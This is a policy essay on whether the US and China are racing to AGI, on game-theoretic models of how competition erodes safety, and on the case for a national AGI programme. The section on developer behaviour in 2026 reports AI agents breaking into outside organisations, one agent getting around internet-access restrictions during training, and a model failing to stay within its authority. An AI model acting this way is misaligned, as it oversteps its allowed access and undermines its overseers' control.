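The closest either government has come to direct participation is a pair of deals under discussion in mid-2026. The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty?* (2026) reported that China's national AI investment fund was finalising talks to join DeepSeek's first outside funding round. The Trump administration was reportedly talking to OpenAI and other laboratories about taking a stake in them. DeepSeek and OpenAI both want to build AGI, so each government would be helping to pay for that work. But a shareholder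 does not necessarily direct the research, and a state fund might invest in DeepSeek for the same reason as any other investor, because it expects the company to grow.

### Do they want the same thing?

AGI has a small place in official Chinese documents. "AI Plus", the main plan for spreading AI through the economy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026 and the most important planning document in China, says the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which commits the government to very little. RAND describes the discussion in Beijing as less abstract than the one in Washington. China's leaders want AI to become a $100 billion industry by 2030, add more than $1 trillion of value in other industries, and strengthen the military.

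Chinese companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek, Alibaba and the head of Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) have all named AGI as an aim, and Amadori and colleagues count Alibaba among the companies aiming at superintelligence. In October 2025 NBC News reported that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence and that some Americans had noticed. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge this report, although it fits poorly with their view that China is not obviously racing.

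These statements are more than marketing or loose translation. Mint reports that Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, and his former student Yang Zhilin, who now leads Moonshot AI, dreamed more than a decade ago of building a machine that could think like a human, so they did not get the idea from recent speeches in Washington.

The money behind these ambitions is much smaller than in the United States. Zhipu raised about $2 billion in total from its funding rounds and stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Transformer also quotes Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, who says that China's strategy of spreading AI widely suits a country with strong industry and plenty of specialised data. On this account, Chinese laboratories have too few advanced chips and too little capital to bet everything on ever-larger models. This explanation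 is plausible, but if a shortage of chips is holding the laboratories back, a larger supply could quickly lead them to abandon this restraint.

American officials have also had different goals. According to Transformer, some officials under President Biden feared that the first country to reach AGI would dominate for good. Under President Trump, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, said that winning meant having the world run on American technology rather than Chinese. Trump has since talked about winning superintelligence, although he uses that word for AI in general.

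China clearly shares Sacks's goal. The House committees note that the State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and that researchers at a Chinese state academy have described a strategy of exporting cheap technology that customers then find hard to replace. Market share is therefore the best-documented goal that the two countries have in common. Competition for it affects national security, but either country could win without building AGI.

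Some critics doubt that AGI could serve as a finishing line. A commentator for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, expects that Chinese laboratories would follow closely if American ones reached superintelligence, much as other countries followed the United States in building the atomic bomb. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) also denies that the contest with China is a race. But the lack of a finishing line would only make a race foolish, since the two governments could still be racing if both believed there was one.

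### The gap in models and computing power

Talk of a race often relies on how close Chinese models are to American ones. In her 2026 article *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, argues that people overstate this closeness. Chinese models have consistently been months behind over the past year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. Qian thinks people still believe China is about to win because they mistake its ambitions for achievements, or assume a few impressive examples are typical.

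The House committees say it is no longer safe to assume that the United States has a six-month lead over China in cybersecurity. In September 2026, an American frontier developer reported that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete tools for breaking into computers about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. NIST found that Zhipu's model was the strongest at cyber tasks of any model with public weights.

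This example departs less from the usual estimate than the committees suggest. A lag of five months is close to one of six, and the comparison is with the best American model of the spring, not of September. The developer that reported the result also competes with Zhipu. The committees have a better argument about safety. Anybody can download the Chinese model and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, which makes it dangerous even if the United States is well ahead.

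The gap in computing power seems to be much wider. Qian writes that the supply of advanced chips and memory now limits Chinese developers more than anything else, and that China is far behind in both. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and spare power is of little use to an AI company without chips. RAND writes that a Chinese state fund of $8.2 billion for AI start-ups and tens of billions from private companies together amount to less than the investment planned for Stargate alone.

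Skilled staff are scarcer in China too. Qian reports that DeepSeek had about one-twentieth as many employees as Anthropic at the end of 2025, and that leading Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth of American salaries. Of 100 leading Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. None of these figures is a direct count of chips, but they all suggest that China has fewer resources for AI than the United States, as does the USCC's finding in November 2026 that China still has much less computing power.

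Even if Chinese models caught up with American ones, that would not show that the two countries had the same goal. South Korea wants to reach 95% of the leaders' performance, and this is not generally taken as proof that it is racing to AGI. A follower can stay close to the leader cheaply by reading published research and by training its own model on a stronger model's answers, a method known as distillation. The House committees conclude that Chinese developers have used distillation on a large scale, through fraudulent accounts, and that much of China's apparent progress depends on it. If they are right, the size of the gap depends partly on how fast Chinese companies can copy. Companies also have a commercial reason to copy, since a customer such as a bank in Brazil will accept a model that is nearly as good and much cheaper.

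The committees' evidence also fits poorly with a race to be first. A developer that depends on copying American models can catch up with them, but it cannot easily overtake them without more research of its own and probably many more chips. A large gap would not show that China had no interest in AGI either, because a country can be far behind and still be trying as hard as it can.

### Do they respond to each other?

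The United States does respond to China, or at least to what its officials believe about China. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Sacks said the model showed how competitive the race was and that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's order on AI. Transformer reports that the Biden administration restricted chip exports partly because it feared a Chinese lead in AGI.

The best evidence that China is responding concerns Anthropic's Mythos model, which can find security flaws in software. According to Mint, some Chinese officials likened it to a nuclear weapon of the AI era. Beijing, knowing that Washington can block foreign access to the best American models, is supporting its own developers through a national fund and making it easier for start-ups to list their shares. The House committees say that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most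 advanced models. China has also warned leading AI researchers and executives not to travel to the United States, according to a Reuters report that Amadori and colleagues cite.

One would expect steps like these early in an arms race, and people who call the race a fiction should take them seriously. It is less clear whether they have anything to do with AGI. A government that fears American hacking tools will want good tools and defences of its own, even if nobody in it has ever thought about AGI. It will also want domestic suppliers if it expects to lose access to foreign ones.

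Other behaviour does not fit a race. Chinese companies still release the weights of many of their strongest models for free, which is a sensible way to win customers but a strange thing to do with a technology they expect to decide the balance of power. Rendall and colleagues note that neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons, and they take American sales of some advanced chips to China as a sign that the United States has not consistently been racing either. Two of the three, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, had written earlier in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that the rhetoric had shifted towards a race and that some people believed one had begun, but that none had.

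### A race among companies

Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that the real race is among companies, mostly American ones, would help explain why American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. They would have reason to do so even if China had no AI industry, because OpenAI would still have to compete with Anthropic and Google. If China were the only competitor, an American company with a lead of several months could slow down a little.

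The company race includes Chinese firms, since Zhipu and Moonshot AI are trying to catch the same leaders. It is also hard to separate from the rivalry between states. In September 2026 Amodei called for AI development to slow down, but wrote that democracies could slow only as much as their lead over China allowed. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. Nobody gave her a clear answer, and the policies she looked at seemed to be based on the idea that a larger lead was always better. If no lead is ever large enough, China will remain a reason for American companies to keep racing one another.

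### How a false belief could start a race

The belief that countries are racing to AGI can become true because people act on it. Suppose American officials wrongly think China is racing, so they restrict exports and start a large programme of their own. Chinese officials conclude from this that the United States is seeking a decisive advantage, and they concentrate their own resources on AGI. American intelligence agencies then report, now correctly, that China is racing. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* describes a collection of essays from Cambridge whose contributors worry more about this effect than about whether the race story is accurate. Rendall and colleagues also think China may feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely accepted.

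Part of this process may already have begun with investment. Wang reports that deals involving foreign investors fell from 54.8% of the value of Chinese venture capital in 2018 to about 20% in 2023, mainly because of US-China tension. New American rules on investment in Chinese AI then drove more foreign firms away. As foreign money left, state money became more important, and Americans now cite it as evidence that Beijing directs the industry, although American policy helped create the need for it.

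Still, American talk of a race cannot fully explain China's AI policy. Beijing named AI a strategic technology in 2017, when American fears of an AI race were only beginning, and it had already backed other industries in the same way. China would probably be spending heavily on AI today even if no American had ever mentioned a race. American words and actions are more likely to affect whether China makes AGI in particular a national priority.

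### Which conditions hold

The two states come closest to meeting the condition that each side responds to the other. Each government watches the other country's models and changes its policies when a strong one appears, though China's known responses have more to do with cybersecurity and access to technology than with AGI. The condition of participation is partly met, since both states help companies that want to build AGI, and may come to own shares in them, but neither is known to direct the work towards that end. The condition of a shared goal is not met on the public evidence, because China's government has not made AGI a priority and American officials disagree about whether it should be one. The two states are therefore in serious economic and military competition over AI, and companies are racing to build AGI, but the two states are not racing each other to it. The judgement about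 China is less certain than the one about the United States, because Chinese leaders can more easily keep a change of policy secret.

A secret programme would be hard to hide completely, because training the largest models takes so many chips and so much electricity. The clearest sign of one in China would be a decision to give one or two laboratories most of the country's advanced chips. Other signs would be the leading Chinese companies all ceasing to publish their models' weights at about the same time, or the national fund using its stake in DeepSeek to push the company towards AGI and away from products. In the United States, a long government contract to deliver AGI, like the one the USCC proposed, would establish that the government was pursuing it.

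The case that China is not racing would be stronger if Chinese laboratories obtained many more chips and still gave away models and sold them to factories. At present nobody can be sure whether they spread their efforts widely by choice or because they lack chips.

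## Models of how competition reduces safety

Even if states are not racing to AGI, companies are, and the usual worry is that they will neglect safety to stay ahead. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when that would be rational and what might prevent it. Its models show which beliefs about risk and reward lead to which choices. They do not predict what any particular company will do, and their conclusions are reliable only to the extent that their assumptions are.

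### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced a model that many later researchers have built on. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

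A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whichever team causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The larger μ is, the more skill matters compared with skipping precautions. A team that drops every precaution closes only a tenth of the gap between the weakest possible team and the strongest if μ is 10, but the whole gap if μ is 1.

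Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All the teams are then in the same position, so it makes sense to look for a Nash equilibrium in which they all choose the same safety level and none could gain by changing its level alone. Each of the *n* teams then wins with probability 1/*n*. Now suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. This is the chance that it was less than ε behind its best rival, and it is the same however many rivals there are.
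- Winning is worth *s* to the team on average, and a rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so winning is better by *se*. The expected gain from cutting safety is therefore ε*se*/μ.
- With probability 1/*n* the team would have won anyway, and it now runs an extra risk of ε for nothing. The expected loss is ε/*n*.

At the equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so *se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = μ/(*ne*). Safety cannot exceed 1, so for two or more teams *s* = min(1, μ/(*ne*)), and the probability of disaster is 1 − *s*. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula. A team without rivals has nothing to gain from cutting safety and would choose *s* = 1.

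If μ is 1, five teams with an enmity of 0.5 choose a safety level of 1/2.5, or 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 0.6. If they merge into two teams and enmity stays the same, *ne* falls to 1, both teams choose total safety and the risk is 0. But if the merger also raises enmity to 1, safety is 0.5 and so is the risk. In this version of the model, risk rises with both the number of teams and their enmity, and doubling either has the same effect. The safety case for merging laboratories into a national project therefore depends partly on whether the remaining rivals would become more hostile.

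### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when the teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses a safety level of *x*/(*ne* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. If every team knows every capability, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, again up to 1. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when μ is 1:

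| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

In every row, risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', and Armstrong and colleagues find that this holds generally. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to make up for it. A leader that knows a rival is close behind also cuts safety, while one that knows it is far ahead can be careful.

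The table also makes the merger look less attractive. When all capabilities are public, going from five teams to two while enmity doubles leaves the risk almost unchanged, at about 0.67. Today's companies can compare their released models on public tests, so this column may be more realistic than the first. But nobody knows how hard AGI will be to build, which is the kind of ignorance Armstrong and colleagues had in mind in 2013.

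Adding teams to a race can lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more to winning than cutting corners does. In that case only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

In the Armstrong model, teams choose how careful to be. Many arguments about AI races reduce this choice to restraint or racing, but differ on which of two games the rivals are playing. The payoffs below are for one side, and higher is better.

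| | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides show restraint | 3 | 4 |
| This side races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both sides race | 2 | 2 |
| This side shows restraint alone | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other side does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other side holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the other side races. Both sides therefore race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. A promise of restraint does not change this, because each side would gain by breaking it. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that the common argument "if we don't build it, they will" has this structure, then disputes it.

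The trust dilemma, also known as the stag hunt, swaps the two highest payoffs. Restraint is now the best reply to restraint, though racing is still the best reply to racing, so each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If the other side shows restraint with probability *p*, restraint pays 4*p* on average and racing pays 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is better when *p* is above 2/3. A government that prefers mutual restraint to every other outcome could therefore still race if it thought the chance of the other side holding back was only 50%.

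Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the United States and China face a trust dilemma over superintelligence. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. A country then does better by holding back if the chance that the other will too is above 1/9, so Katzke and Futerman think inspections could work even if they were far from perfect.

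But the fall from 2/3 to 1/9 comes entirely from the numbers chosen for the payoffs. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers to consider only the order of the payoffs in the paper's tables. That order determines which game the two sides are playing, but how much trust they need depends on the sizes of the payoffs, which nobody has measured.

### What decides which game it is

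In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) worked out when a race between two countries is a prisoner's dilemma and when it is not.

Each of the two countries chooses either a baseline strategy or an accelerated one that spends less on reducing risk. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff of *A*, and the other receives *B* for adopting the technology later. If both choose the same strategy, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the more careful country's chance falls to *x*. If at least one accelerates, each country's payoff falls by *c* to account for the added danger of war, misuse or loss of control.

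Suppose AGI is worth *A* to the first country to build it and *B* to the second, and a careful country has a chance *x* of beating a reckless one. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first by 0.5 − *x*, which is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this is more than the shared cost *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, they are in a coordination game like the trust dilemma, where mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. For example, if *A* is 10, *B* is 4 and *x* is 0.25, accelerating is worth 0.25 × 6 = 1.5. A shared cost of 1 would then produce a prisoner's dilemma, and a shared cost of 2 would produce a coordination game.

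In both games, the best response to a racing rival is to race. This is because the models assume that one racing country exposes both to the full risk of disaster, so the second adds no risk by racing too. If a second racer made disaster more likely, restraint could be the better choice even against a racing rival. Abraham and colleagues list this change among those that would alter their results.

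In another version of the model, the countries choose again and again until AGI arrives. Each can then threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates even once. The threat is more effective when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, because each country then has more future cooperation to lose. People who announce that AGI is imminent may therefore make restraint harder to sustain, even if they mean to encourage caution. The threat also works only if both countries do better in the meantime by holding back than by racing, which may not be true if faster progress brings in more revenue. And it is useless if neither country can tell what the other is doing. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, extends this kind of analysis to risks that build up over time and finds that these risks could create the conditions for cooperation.

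Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries are equally strong. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop that assumption and find four possible situations. Both states may pause because they greatly fear a catastrophe, or both may race, which is most likely when they are nearly level. They may face a trust dilemma. Or the leader may pause while the weaker state races in the hope of overtaking it. This last possibility weakens the case for the leading country to set an example, since its pause might tempt the other to speed up.

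The boundaries between these situations depend on assumed numbers. Roussel and colleagues give racing a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing none. They draw the 15% from surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, but those researchers were not estimating how much danger a race would add. Two of the seven authors also work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence. Their general conclusion that pausing can be in a state's own interest still holds, because it requires only that the state think losing control would be bad enough.

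### Seeing whether a rival has slowed down

Armstrong and colleagues' finding that ignorance is safest depends on each team choosing its level of safety only once. When teams cannot react to each other, they can use information only to judge how much safety they need to give up. If they can react, a developer that slows down may also be able to count on its rival to notice and do the same.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that each keep developing a dangerous technology until they stop for good. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, and the danger eventually outweighs the profits, neither will go beyond a certain point. A company that stops there knows that its rival will stop too. If each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may continue for ever, which makes disaster certain.

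Trust also matters, because a company may suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. With too little trust, the companies always race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race to the end. Better monitoring does not always help when trust is moderate, because each company may prefer to wait until it has seen the other stop, in which case neither stops.

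Fudenberg and Koh's second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), models companies that can pause and start again. Safety research advances at a steady speed, and there is a risk of disaster whenever the leading company gets ahead of it. Companies can race, or they can pace, meaning that the leader waits for safety research to catch up. Only racing is stable if the risk is low, only pacing is stable if it is high, and either can last in between. Secrecy makes pacing harder, because a company that can hide a new model for a while can build a lead before its rival responds. On this account, companies that want their rivals to slow down should be open about their unreleased models.

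*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories moving from AI that can automate programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. If a common rule sets how much computing power they use to make models more capable, they take 69 months and the risk is about 4%. If the only rule is that each must devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, the risk is still 54%. A laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals match only part of its slowdown.

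These figures illustrate an argument and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that racing laboratories would put half their computing power into research. The model therefore shows what would follow if laboratories were racing this hard, but not whether they are. It helps in judging the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit speed, so in Gan's model each company gains as much as before from going faster.

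All of these models assume that the players calculate well, and real people often don't. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of volunteers repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, riskier kind that paid more at the time. Fear of falling behind, the opponent's behaviour and the participant's own early choices all drove unsafe choices. A taste for risk alone could not explain the results. The experiment is useful evidence about competitive pressure, but it does not show how people behave when a disaster would hit everyone, because volunteers who chose unsafe development endangered only their own winnings.

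### Where the assumptions may fail

Most of these models have a single winner. According to the evidence in the previous section, Chinese developers were only months behind the leaders. If coming second by a few months does little harm, there is less reason to cut corners. In the RAND model, *B* would then be close to *A*, and a country would gain almost nothing by accelerating. Abraham and colleagues allow that being second might even be better, since a follower can learn from the leader's work.

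In the Armstrong model, only the winner can cause a disaster. With several winners, the overall risk can be higher. If two developers each build a powerful system with a 10% risk of disaster, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 19%.

The models also assume that safety slows development. Rendall and colleagues state that it is faster and easier to develop AGI without regard for safety, and *To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier model, defines safe development as slower and more expensive. There is some truth in this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors.

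But some safety work also makes a product better. Teaching a model to do what its users ask is part of the alignment problem, and it also makes a chatbot worth paying for. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that an accident can delay development more than caution would if the public turns against the technology. The assumption is most convincing for precautions against rare disasters, which customers do not notice until something goes wrong.

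Treating a state as a single player is the most doubtful of the three assumptions. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments decide how fast their companies develop AI, but neither the US nor the Chinese government is known to do this for AGI. An agreement between the two governments would not end the race among companies unless each government could bind its own. A government with that power could also slow the race at home before any foreign rival agreed to anything, a useful option that the two-country models leave out.

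Governments and companies may also want different things. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies care about a disaster only because it ends their profits, and the two note that pacing would be easier if companies also counted the harm to society. A government ought to count that harm, so applying models of companies to states may make states look more reckless than they are. But some officials may care more about prestige or the next election, which would make their governments more like the companies in the model.

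### How developers behaved in 2026

In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach, as Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin*. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would keep going even if everyone else paused, so both men were in effect describing a trust dilemma. Their answers are weak evidence, because a company that secretly planned to race would have reason to say the same thing.

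Policies are better evidence than interviews. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy closely resembles the Armstrong model with public capabilities, where the leader's caution depends on the size of its lead. It would also make sense for a company in a trust dilemma that did not expect its rivals to hold back. The change shows that competition affected Anthropic's safety policy, but it does not show which game the company is in.

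The pauses a few months later fit the models less well. In August, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had suspended some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

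In September an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. The company then paused all other training involving tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

Both companies paused without waiting for a treaty or a law, which counts against the simple claim that no company will slow down while its rivals are free to continue. In the terms of the RAND model, the July break-in may have convinced them that *c* was larger than they had thought, and that they would bear some of it directly, through investigations, lawsuits and lost customers. The episode also weakens the assumption that safety slows development, since OpenAI lost weeks of training because of poor containment. It is impossible to say whether enough caution in the spring would have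 delayed the company more or less than that.

However, the pauses were short or covered only part of each company's work, and they came after something had gone wrong. The models mostly concern whether a developer will give up a lead to prevent a disaster that has not yet happened. OpenAI came closer to this when it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), it did so because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authority in the company's own tests. But OpenAI had started releasing the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, only weeks earlier, so waiting was easier for it than for a company with nothing new to sell.

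## The case for a national AGI programme

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest case for a national AGI programme in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay published in June 2024. In one chapter, *The Project*, he predicts that the US government will take charge of building AGI by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The companies might stay private, like Boeing and Lockheed Martin, which build aircraft for the Pentagon.

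Aschenbrenner mainly forecasts a national AGI project, which he thinks is inevitable but not certain to go well. He also argues that it is the only sane option, and that argument needs five premises to be true. AGI must be near enough to plan for, and it must give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. A hostile state must have a real chance of getting it first. Companies must be unable to protect or govern it, and a state programme must be faster or safer than they are. Some evidence for one premise counts against another.

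### How near AGI is

Aschenbrenner expects AGI in about 2027 and superintelligence by 2030. He gets these dates by extending two trends: each year, developers were using far more computing power, and better algorithms were roughly tripling what each unit of it could do. He argues that if both trends continue, models will learn to do the work of AI researchers, which will speed up progress further.

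Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, gave a similar date a year later. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable task done on a computer better and more cheaply than people, unless there is a serious effort to prevent it. In the same volume, the political scientist Sarah Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away.

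The main objection is that more computing power does not guarantee a given ability by a given year. Soon after Aschenbrenner's essay appeared, Kannegieter (2024) argued that its dates relied on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Dubach later checked the essay's forecasts in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. The lack of a government project so far is only weak evidence against Aschenbrenner, because his dates for one extend to 2028.

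Even a one-in-five chance of AGI within five years would justify starting on security now, since good security takes years to build. Buying hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of chips requires more confidence that AGI is near, because chips go out of date within a few years. A government that bought them in 2027 for an AGI that arrived in 2045 would have wasted nearly all the money. The first premise therefore supports preparation on almost any forecast, but it supports a crash programme only if AGI is expected soon.

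### Superintelligence and nuclear deterrence

In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner illustrates decisive advantage with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, roughly as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, and plenty of time to dig in. But the coalition, whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that pace, a lead of two or three years would give about the same advantage as the coalition had.

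The comparison works only if the leader keeps the technology to itself long enough to use it. Katzke and Futerman note that if AI spread gradually through economies, as the inventions of the Industrial Revolution did, the leading state might not gain a decisive military advantage. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) likewise describes the contest as a marathon to put AI to use rather than a sprint to invent AGI. On this view, an army that used AI well could beat one whose country had merely built it first.

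Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. A nuclear state deters attack by keeping a second strike, the ability to retaliate after being hit first. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale therefore counts a state as having a decisive strategic advantage only if it can disable every other state's arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage.

Aschenbrenner thinks a state with superintelligence could meet that standard. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of mouse-sized drones could sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. *Against racing to AGI*, which opposes a race, also lists submarine tracking and rapid attacks on command systems among the ways AI could undermine deterrence.

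James Fearon gives the most detailed reply. A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, trucks, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of things would have to go right, and the attacker could never rehearse the whole operation. In an invented example, a strike with 1,000 essential steps, each independent and 99.9% reliable, would succeed only 37% of the time. Partial success is not much use either. Russia or China could do vast damage to the United States with only 5% of its arsenal, according to *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of a podcast interview.

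Fearon is just as doubtful about a perfect missile defence. A state facing one can add decoys or use missiles that change course at random. Its agents could also smuggle a bomb in the way gangs smuggle drugs. Russia has already developed a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it was worried about American missile defences. If sensors made the oceans transparent, Russia could keep missile submarines in Lake Baikal, beyond the reach of anti-submarine forces.

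Fearon puts a lot of trust in isolating nuclear command systems from outside networks. Spies have breached isolated systems before, and Aschenbrenner lists infiltrating an isolated nuclear weapons programme among the things intelligence agencies can do. But a cyberattack on command systems would probably work only temporarily. Fearon argues that the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government to remove the threat permanently.

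A better answer from believers in decisive advantage is that countermeasures take time. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that progress used to be slow enough for nuclear states to adapt to each new threat, and that automated military research could leave them without time to do so. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, also thinks a large lead in AI could let one nuclear power disarm another. But the attacker would also need time to manufacture the sensors, drones and interceptors, and rivals would probably notice. Decoys and dispersal are usually quicker and cheaper than the weapons needed to defeat them. Fearon's case is therefore strong if factories keep working at roughly their present speed, but much weaker if robots can build more robot factories within months.

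Even if Fearon is right, AGI would give the state that owned it considerable advantages. He accepts that it could help a state seize or defend territory that a nuclear rival would not risk its cities for, and gives a Chinese attack on Taiwan as an example. States without nuclear weapons would be even more vulnerable. But he worries most that AGI could help terrorists and other small groups make biological and chemical weapons. That risk gives governments good reason to stop dangerous models from spreading, but little reason to build one first.

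### How China could get there first

This premise requires only that China might build AGI first. The public evidence does not show that China is racing to do so, and Aschenbrenner himself wrote that its leaders had not yet grasped AGI's importance. He expected them to grasp it eventually, and then to compete by building more than the United States and stealing its algorithms.

The forecast about building has not held up well so far. He noted that China had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and that it could already make adequate AI chips at two to three times the American cost for the same performance. He therefore expected power, not chips, to limit the largest projects. But Qian reported that by 2026 chips and memory were the tighter limit.

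The forecast about theft is more plausible, but it makes guarding the laboratories more urgent than hurrying them. If China's shortest route to AGI is to copy American work, every American advance also brings China closer, so hurrying could even make things worse. Speed matters more if China could build AGI alone.

Aschenbrenner would fear a Chinese victory even if it led to no war, because a dictator with obedient robots and near-perfect lie detection might never lose power. Past dictators needed soldiers and police, who could refuse orders or join a revolt. He says his case rests on the ability of free societies to notice and correct their mistakes, not on the superiority of American values, since he does not know which values are right. His argument about permanent dictatorship is powerful, and it would also apply to an American government that held the same technology without effective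 checks.

### Protecting a model from spies

A developer has to protect both its model's weights and its algorithmic secrets, the methods that make training work. Aschenbrenner thinks these secrets could be worth as much as having a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger. A researcher could give many of them away in an hour's conversation.

RAND's study *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels by the attackers each could stop. The first keeps out amateurs, and the fifth should defeat most top-priority operations by the most capable states. A later RAND report applies similar levels to algorithmic insights, which it considers much harder to contain because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. According to *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, most developers are at the second or third level, and reaching the fifth could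 take five years of research and a huge investment. These are outsiders' estimates, and companies do not publish enough for anyone to check them.

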